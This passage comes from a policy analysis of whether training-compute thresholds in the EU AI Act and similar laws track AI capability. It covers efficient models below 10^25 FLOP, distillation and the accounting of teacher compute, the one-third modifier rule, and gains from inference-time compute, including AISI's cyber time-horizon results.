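Capability and loss have moved separately. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar pretraining loss, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models. Loss then began to fall quickly, but two capability indices showed no matching change in trend. According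 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. A test of single-token predictions would not measure that difference.

The argument for compute thresholds assumes that compute predicts loss and that loss predicts capability. The first assumption has therefore proved more reliable than the second. A regulator who had perfectly forecast GPT-5.2's pretraining loss would have expected a model about as good as GPT-4.

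### Models that a 10^25 line gets wrong

Individual models show more concretely how much the capability associated with a 10^25 threshold has changed. GPT-4 is a natural point of comparison because it was the leading model when the EU negotiated the AI Act, and its estimated training compute is slightly above the threshold. The following table uses the 6ND formula to estimate training compute for seven models whose developers published parameter and training-token counts.

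The scores are percentages on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Random guessing would score 25%. The scores for the two DeepSeek models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 405B come from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. GPT-4's score comes from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Claude 3, and the others come from the models' own developers.

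| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | Result of a 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not published | Not published | About 2 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | 36 | Covered |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 35 | Missed, level with GPT-4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51 | Covered |
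| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 49 | Missed, stronger |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59 | Missed, stronger |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 75 | Missed, stronger |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 88 | Missed, stronger |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 86 | Missed, stronger |

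Six of the seven models with published figures match or beat GPT-4 and fall below 10^25 FLOP. These are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the largest developers rarely publish such figures. The table therefore proves that this misclassification happens but can't show how common it is among all models.

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so its pre-training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

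DeepSeek also published the hardware time, about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed for this kind of work as H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and 35% utilisation, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the other estimate. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, so the true utilisation would be about half that. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs. Post-training took only about 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours.

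Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B avoids the uncertainty about GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after the Llama model and scored eight points higher, with less than a tenth of the compute. If the compute needed for a given score halves every eight months, five months of progress would reduce it by a factor of only about 1.5. The rest of the gap reflects different choices by the two companies. Meta, for instance, chose a dense model, which is simpler to train than a mixture of experts. Two companies' training efficiency can therefore differ in the same year by as much as several years of average progress, and a FLOP threshold does not account for that difference.

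GPQA Diamond is a single test, so it may overstate a model's capability. It has only 198 questions, which leaves a margin of error of several points, so DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4 are effectively tied. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 got their scores by reasoning at length before answering, which uses computation that training totals don't include. But Kimi K2 scored 75, about twice GPT-4's score, without relying on a separate reasoning mode.

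The AI Act counts post-training compute, which might put the two newest models over its threshold. To reach it, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2.5, would have had to use another 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP after pre-training, or 70% of the pre-training total. Z.ai, which made GLM-5, would have needed 3.2 × 10^24, or 47%. For DeepSeek-R1, post-training was an estimated 20% of the total. Shares well above that are no longer implausible, but the developers have not published the figures needed to tell whether either model crossed the threshold.

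Compute thresholds also capture some less capable models. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a dense model from June 2024, on 9 trillion tokens. The training took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the model scored 81% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with GPT-4's 86%.

The missed models may not count as errors under the AI Act, because the Act's criterion is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and GPT-4 stopped being among those long ago. In DeepSeek's own comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65, six points more than DeepSeek-V3. On the same test, Kimi K2.5 scored 88, two months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92. Judging by these scores, the line correctly leaves out several models that were merely better than the best of 2023, but whether it should cover Kimi K2.5 is debatable. For a regulator who wanted to cover every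 model at least as capable as GPT-4, the line would be almost useless by now.

### Hooker's critique and the reinvestment reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the most detailed case against relying on compute. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that thresholds as governments have implemented them are short-sighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. Hooker gives three main reasons:

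- The relationship between compute and performance is changing quickly, and better data, fine-tuning and model designs keep lowering the compute a given capability needs.
- Many techniques improve a model with little or no extra training. Examples are prompting it to reason step by step, letting it look things up and giving it tools.
- Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can say in advance that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26.

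Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform larger, older ones. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, beats Falcon 180B, from 2023, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on over four times as much data, which weakens the example as evidence against a compute threshold. The 6ND formula (six times parameters times training tokens) gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B, a gap of about fivefold. A fivefold reduction in less than a year is still much faster than Ho and colleagues' average, and DeepSeek-V3 has since become a stronger example than any Hooker had.

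Hooker's third reason holds up best. Owen's results on individual tasks support it, as does the lack of any published forecast of the number of training operations at which a particular dangerous skill would appear. The reason applies equally to moving and fixed thresholds.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that more efficient training has two effects. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and the developers with the most compute can build more capable models (the performance effect). If those developers reinvest their savings, the largest training runs will continue to produce the most capable models, and the same developers will usually be the first to encounter a new danger. Regulators then have some time to learn about the danger before the capability behind it becomes cheap.

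Gundlach and colleagues' findings strengthen this reply. If the most valuable improvements save more compute in larger runs, big developers benefit more from them than small ones. They estimate that frontier companies have seen efficiency gains of thousands-fold or more, while small developers have seen gains closer to those from better hardware. The growth of training runs is also consistent with the reply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months, so companies have not responded to better algorithms by using less compute.

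OpenAI's recent history fits the reply less well. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a clearly weaker reasoner released earlier that year. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from post-training a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Both models were probably far above 10^25, however, and a threshold that only has to separate leading models from the rest can still work if compute doesn't rank the leaders correctly.

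Erben and colleagues accept that limited role. They recommend using compute to identify the most advanced current models but advise against using it to track a specific level of capability over time. Hooker objects mostly to the second use, and the reinvestment reply supports only the first.

At the rates given above, the compute used for the leading training run and the compute needed to match an older model diverge quickly. Suppose the leading run takes 10^25 FLOP. If frontier compute doubles every six months, the leading run 32 months later would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, matching the original model would by then take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/600 as much.

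Falling compute requirements matter more for some risks than for others. Some risks shrink once defenders have better models too. For example, a company can use a newer system to find the security flaws that an older one could exploit. Help with making a biological weapon remains dangerous because the older model's instructions work just as well after a better model exists, and vaccines and screening take years to improve. For that kind of risk, the time available to prepare runs from when a very large training run first produces the capability to when a cheap run can.

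## Can a capable model be built below the line from an existing one?

Yes, and developers do it routinely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took another company's open-weight model, fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own R1 model, and brought it close to R1's level in competition mathematics. The fine-tuning probably took less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. A developer who works this way benefits from R1's training run, but the new model's compute total does not include that run.

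### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The teacher writes several answers to each prompt, including its reasoning.
3. The developer throws away answers that are wrong or hard to read.
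4. The student trains on the rest as it would on any other text, by predicting each token and adjusting its parameters.

In reinforcement learning, a model must produce a good answer by itself before training can reward it, and a small model may almost never do so on a hard problem. In distillation, the small model instead gets a complete solution to learn from every time.

A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can use those as well as its text. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The finished text shows only the token it picked. With the probabilities, the developer can train the student to minimise

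−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

where each p is the teacher's probability for a token and each q is the student's. If the student's probabilities are 50%, 20% and 30%, the result is 1.02. The lowest possible value is 0.90, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. Each token of text then carries information about the alternatives too.

In a third version, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Researchers were still developing this method in 2026. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work on combining several teachers' skills in one student and on students that surpass their teacher.

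### What students can do

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known case in *DeepSeek-R1*. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same set of about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 involved reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, instead using reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

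The table gives percentage scores on three tests: AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians; GPQA Diamond, the science test used in the previous section; and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The compute figures are estimates based on the 6ND formula, assuming 18 trillion training tokens for the Qwen models. R1's figure includes post-training, assumed to be 20% of the total.

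| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 3.5 × 10^24, plus the reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 8 × 10^23 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
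| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 2 × 10^23 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | Not published | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Almost all of the student's training compute comes from its original pre-training. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the 32B model saw each one twice, the fine-tuning took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of the pre-training compute. Even at 32,000 tokens per example, the share would have been about 0.3%.

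The distilled 32B model beat the one trained without a teacher by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. The comparison covers only one reinforcement-learning recipe, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. But Guo and colleagues conclude that small models trained with their reinforcement-learning method and no teacher need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

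Distillation and reinforcement learning also work together. DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its students' training to isolate the effect of distillation, but found that adding it brought significant further gains. In a 2025 project called DeepScaleR, another group applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5B student, and the resulting model surpassed OpenAI's o1-preview in competition mathematics.

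Erben and colleagues cite an earlier case from 2023 involving grade-school word problems. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80% of them right. Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data (text written by a model) raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, with compute equal to about 2% of what its original training used. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

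### Where students fall short

The 32B student trails R1 by about seven points on AIME and nine on each of the other two tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so seven points is about two problems. The smaller students do much worse, and the 1.5B student's score on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Reasoning methods seem to transfer to small models better than knowledge does. The 7B student beats GPT-4o by 46 points in mathematics, but it started from a model specialised in that subject. On GPQA Diamond, where scientific knowledge matters more, it is slightly behind. Guo and colleagues write that this student outperforms GPT-4o "across the board", which their own GPQA figures contradict. If this holds more widely, small students would be less concerning for risks that depend on specialist knowledge than for risks that depend mostly on careful multi-step reasoning.

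The tests reported for the students all cover mathematics, science or programming, so they are weak evidence that a student matches its teacher at other tasks, such as recalling obscure facts or carrying out a long project. Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason flexibly across subjects, though they cite research in which this ability improved markedly at around 1.6 billion parameters. A student's lack of breadth would do little to reassure a regulator worried about one dangerous skill.

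Distillation also requires an existing teacher model. DeepSeek's researchers say that going beyond the current limits of AI may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. On that view, distillation mainly spreads existing capabilities. This fits the previous section's argument that the largest training runs usually reach new capabilities first.

### Should the teacher's compute count?

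Developers use compute three times when they train a student model on synthetic data: to train the teacher, to run the teacher to generate the data, and to train the student. Training the student counts toward the student's total, but the law is less clear about whether the other two uses do.

Recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but would still leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, for several reasons:

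- Developers can store the text and use it to train other models, so generating it resembles preparing a dataset more than training a model.
- An auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which model. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed.
- The cost of each example depends on how much the developer discards. A developer might keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred.
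- A company that writes synthetic data itself should not face a stricter count than one that acquires the same kind of data elsewhere.

The European Commission's guidelines partly follow the recital. A provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data with a teacher model, unless the data are public, because public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text. The count includes discarded answers, so a company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher, whether or not the data are public.

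An invented example shows how this can decide a model's classification. A company trains a 70-billion-parameter student model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 6 trillion came from a teacher model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The teacher generated 24 trillion tokens, and the company kept a quarter of them. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 2 × (1 × 10^11) × (2.4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's own training took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

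| What goes into the total | Who would count it this way | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | Erben and colleagues; the Commission, if the data are public | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Also generating the text that the company kept | Neither | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Also generating the text that it discarded | The Commission, if the data are private | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
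| Also training the teacher | Neither | 3.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

The student is the same model in every row, but its classification under the Commission's rule depends on whether the public can get the data, which doesn't affect what the model can do. The exemption makes sense for a developer who finds synthetic text on the web and can't know how much compute was used to generate it, but less sense for the company that generated the text and has the records.

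Generation matters this much only when a developer uses synthetic data on the scale of pre-training. Writing the data takes more compute than training on them once if

r × T > 3 × S

where T and S are the numbers of parameters that the teacher and student use per token, and r is the number of tokens generated for each one kept. In the example, r × T is 400 billion and 3 × S is 210 billion. The DeepSeek students were nowhere near the scale at which this could affect their classification. Even if R1 had written ten answers for every one that DeepSeek kept, at 5,000 tokens each, generating them would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the 32B student's total.

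Providers may also find the Commission's rule hard to apply. A company that pays to use another company's model over the internet knows how many tokens it received, but often doesn't know how many parameters the model has. It would have to guess, and could have little confidence that its estimate was within the guidelines' 30% margin of error.

Erben and colleagues treat distillation from probabilities differently from distillation from text. They would count the computation that a frozen teacher uses to produce its probabilities, because they consider these specific to the model in training. That is right for on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own answers. It is less convincing when the teacher scores a fixed text, because a developer could store those probabilities and use them for other students with the same tokenizer. Erben and colleagues list distillation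 among the accounting problems they leave unsolved.

Leaving out the teacher's training can affect the compute count even when the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. To build R1, DeepSeek trained an intermediate version with reinforcement learning, had it write reasoning examples, and then fine-tuned the original base model on them. The guidelines exclude compute used to train a parent model in distillation, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this might exclude the intermediate version's reinforcement learning from R1's total, although it was an important source of R1's abilities. But the guidelines' general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which suggests including it.

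Still, adding the teacher's whole training run would usually be worse than leaving it out. Any student of the teacher in the example would then exceed 10^25 FLOP, even one that did as badly on GPQA Diamond as DeepSeek's 1.5B student. Nobody knows how to assign a fair share either, because there is no reliable way to convert an improvement in the student into an amount of the teacher's compute, as Erben and colleagues point out. A regulator would probably learn more from seeing the teacher named in the provider's documentation than from any adjusted total.

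### When a modifier becomes a provider

DeepSeek's student models began as other companies' models, which raises the question of who is responsible for them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

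The limit is relative because modifying a large model with a given amount of data takes more compute than modifying a small one. If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

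Typical fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute. To become the 32B student's provider, DeepSeek would have had to use about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on it, roughly 800 times what it used by the estimate above. Fine-tuning the word-problem model took about 2% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the pre-training compute. Even R1's post-training took only an estimated 20% of the total compute, or 25% of the pre-training compute, so another company could have done all of it on DeepSeek's base model without reaching the limit.

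The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the test, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking". According to its general FAQ, the high limit is meant to let most developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden. That aim is reasonable, since a much lower limit could turn many small companies into providers. But the guidelines also justify the limit on the grounds that a modification of this size can be expected to change a model significantly, and the cases above show that much smaller ones can do so too, at least for particular skills. Another study in the same Joint Research Centre collection proposes a framework for classifying modified models by changes in their behaviour.

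The one-third rule can also exempt a company that modifies a model from provider duties even when the total compute, or the company's own addition, exceeds the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so under the indicative test the second company is not a provider and has no duty to notify. The first company has no such duty either, because its own model never crossed the threshold. For a much larger original, such as Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, so a modifier could use more than 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. Erben and colleagues suggest that when two companies train a model in succession, notification should depend on their combined total.

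### What a regulator learns from the teacher

A defender of compute thresholds could reply that these gaps matter little because a capable student model needs a capable teacher, and the teacher will already be above the threshold. The regulator would then know roughly what the student could do before anyone trained it.

Oversight of the teacher covers the student best when one company makes both models and keeps the teacher's weights private. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a cheaper model for sale in the EU. The company must already have evaluated the teacher for dangerous capabilities, and because the student will usually be weaker, the results give the AI Office a rough upper limit on the student's capabilities. The guidelines also treat a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. This might cover some distilled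 versions, though a student with its own large pre-training run would seem to be a new model.

Even then, the evaluation covers the teacher's abilities better than the student's safeguards. Training a student on a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems does not teach it when to refuse a request, so the company would still have to test the student's behaviour separately.

The reply works only if the teacher was above the threshold, and R1 probably wasn't. Its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, under half of the EU's figure, and the students in the table were also under half. A regulator relying on compute alone would have had no reason to examine any of them, even though R1 performed about as well on several tests as OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time.

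When a provider releases a teacher's weights, anyone can use the model to produce training data or fine-tune it directly, and the provider cannot withdraw the copies. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning could compromise the safety protections of a public model such as R1. If an open-weight teacher were above 10^25, its provider would have to assess its risks, which could give the regulator an early warning about what its students might do. But the duties to reduce risks and report incidents would fall on the teacher's provider, which may not know that a particular student exists.

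A regulator may also not know which model was the teacher. The AI Office can ask the provider, but the provider can't always answer fully. According to Guo and colleagues, the base model for R1 trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the researchers accept that their model may have learned from them indirectly.

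## What happens when capability comes from computation at the time of use?

A finished model does better on many tasks when its user lets it compute for longer. Unlike distillation, which requires a short training run, this adds nothing to the model's training compute. In 2026 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), giving leading models twenty times as much computation let them reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a person about 14 hours, up from about 2. No compute threshold now in force accounts for this effect.

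### How a fixed model gets better answers

Producing an answer takes roughly 2 × N × T operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token and T is the number of tokens. Training fixes N, but whoever runs the model can choose a larger T.

A model can use more tokens by reasoning for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, checks them and goes back when something looks wrong. An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, also runs code and reacts to the result. The Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero shows how much extra computation at the time of use can matter. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reports that its final network had a rating of 3,055 without searching ahead, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 when it searched through possible continuations. That gap implies that the version without search would win about one game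 in 200,000 against the other.

Another way is to make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 problems. In 457 of the 500 pairings of model and problem, at least one program was correct. When the model judged its own three programs, it submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, often because it failed to return a usable choice. Selecting the program that passed the most examples in the problem statement produced a correct submission in 453 cases.

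Several copies of a model can also work as a team, with one planning or reviewing while others do parts of the job, but the gains are less dependable. When Yang and colleagues had a second copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review an agent's work after every two steps, the agent completed 55 of 160 tasks in everyday apps, compared with 78 without the reviews. They tested only one simple arrangement, and better-organised teams may do much better.

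### What twenty times the compute buys

The hacking result comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*. AISI used more than 70 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. It then calculated each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task at which the model has an 80% chance of success. The horizon of the leading models was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them.

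In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the last. But the computation is tiny compared with training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so 50 million tokens take about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

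Part of the improvement comes from removing a token limit on the test. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A small budget therefore stops the agent partway through the longest tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating this effect from true inference scaling, in which a model improves by spending more relative to what a person would cost. The distinction matters for forecasting the economics of AI, but a regulator worried about a 14-hour attack mainly needs to know whether the model can finish it.

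Gains from extra computation at the time of use vary a great deal between fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on five benchmarks, giving them much more computation than usual and allowing repeated submissions.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
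| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The small gains in software are unsurprising, since those budgets were already large and rose less than twofold. Extra compute failed most clearly on HealthBench, where over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI suggests that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. If so, a training-compute threshold is more likely to understate a model's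 danger in hacking than in fields where feedback is slow, such as laboratory biology, which none of these benchmarks covers.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher, was among the first to work out what this means for compute thresholds. Ord proposes a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute:

effective training compute ≈ C × m^0.7

where C is the model's actual training compute and m is the factor by which its user increases inference compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with 10^24 × 10^2.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26. Ord rounds this to 10^27. The original model is a factor of ten below the EU's threshold, and its performance would match that of a model well above California's. By the same formula, it would need only about 27 times the usual inference to perform like a model trained with 10^25.

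The exponent is very uncertain. Ord drew it from a 2021 paper on board games and a 2023 analysis, both older than today's reasoning models. In a revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that ten times more inference is worth between three and ten times more pre-training. Over a 10,000-fold increase, that range would place the example model between about 10^26 and 10^28.

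Models also differ in how much they gain from extra computation. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents on 161 tasks, moving Gemini 3.1 Pro from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting multiplied its output by 2.6 and raised its score by 23.6 points. GPT-5.4's output rose by a similar factor, but its scores at the three settings differed by at most 3.7 points. A regulator therefore could not use one formula to convert inference compute into training compute for every model.

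Ord objects to the obvious fix, which is to add inference compute to the total. He argues that a threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, while the new total would depend on how each user runs them. The same downloaded model would be below the threshold on one person's computer and above it on another's, and its developer would have no way of knowing.

Adding the compute spent during use to the training total does not work either. A 50-million-token hacking attempt takes only about 10^19 FLOP, which is negligible next to a training total of 5 × 10^24. If everyone's use were counted, a popular chatbot could cross the threshold without becoming any more capable. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as use, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would double its total once its users had processed 45 trillion.

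### Whether the gains run out

Ord qualified the argument by pointing out that many techniques for using more inference compute reach a plateau, beyond which further computation achieves nothing. Running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the usual compute might therefore waste most of it. Ord expected developers to push the plateaus back, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

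The 2026 results largely support this for tasks that an agent can check. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models they tested, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no plateau.

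However, newer models gain more than older ones from the same extra compute, so larger budgets widen the gap between them. Extra inference can help a weaker model match a stronger one running on a small budget, but the stronger model can use a large budget too. Ord's argument therefore applies more to whether a model below the threshold can reach a fixed level of danger than to whether it can catch up with the leading models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the leading models, so inference scaling undermines the EU's rule somewhat less than it would undermine a rule meant to catch every model that could, say, carry out a particular attack.

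Yang and colleagues tested the substitution by giving their five inexpensive models up to four times the usual token limit and comparing them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. Opus solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems. With the higher limit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 46 to 52, while GLM-5, whose pre-training stayed below the EU's threshold, rose only from 39 to 41. On the app tasks, the best of the five reached 82 out of 160, against 148 for Opus. Flash matched Opus in programming, with 99 out of 100 once the experimenters had supplied a software library that Opus lacked, but Flash did so in a single attempt.

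The substitution was not always cheaper. Flash's best mathematics result cost $0.18 per problem at DeepSeek's peak price and $0.09 at the off-peak price, compared with $0.10 for Opus. These results count against the idea that a little extra inference makes a small model equal to a large one. They are much weaker evidence about Ord's 10,000-fold increase, since by his formula a fourfold increase is worth only 2.6 times more training.

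### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Developers teach models to use long reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, which has changed what training compute consists of. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 took about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. The new reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

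The best-known case is GPT-5, which is stronger than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and no figure for GPT-5. Each earlier version of GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

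Epoch AI attributes the smaller final training run to competition and a lack of time, which left OpenAI without the experiments and data to scale up post-training on a model of GPT-4.5's size. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but legal thresholds apply only to the computation used in the final training run.

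The EU's rule would presumably have covered both models anyway. But if Epoch AI's illustrative savings applied in full to GPT-4.5, reaching its performance would have taken about a ninth of the compute, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI considers three of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, likely to be below the threshold already. Kimi K2.5, the 2026 model that far outscored Llama 3.1 405B with much less pre-training, may be below it too, but its post-training compute is unpublished.

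The fall in OpenAI's training compute may have been temporary. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute would soon match pre-training compute and could not keep growing so fast. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen rapidly since February 2026, which fits a return to larger runs, but the company published no compute figures with that result. Ord cites reports that xAI had already used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP.

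### What current law counts

Existing thresholds impose no duties based on inference compute. *Beyond Training*, published by Samar Ansari in September 2026, finds that neither the EU AI Act nor the revoked American executive order addresses it. California's definition of a frontier model counts only operations used in training.

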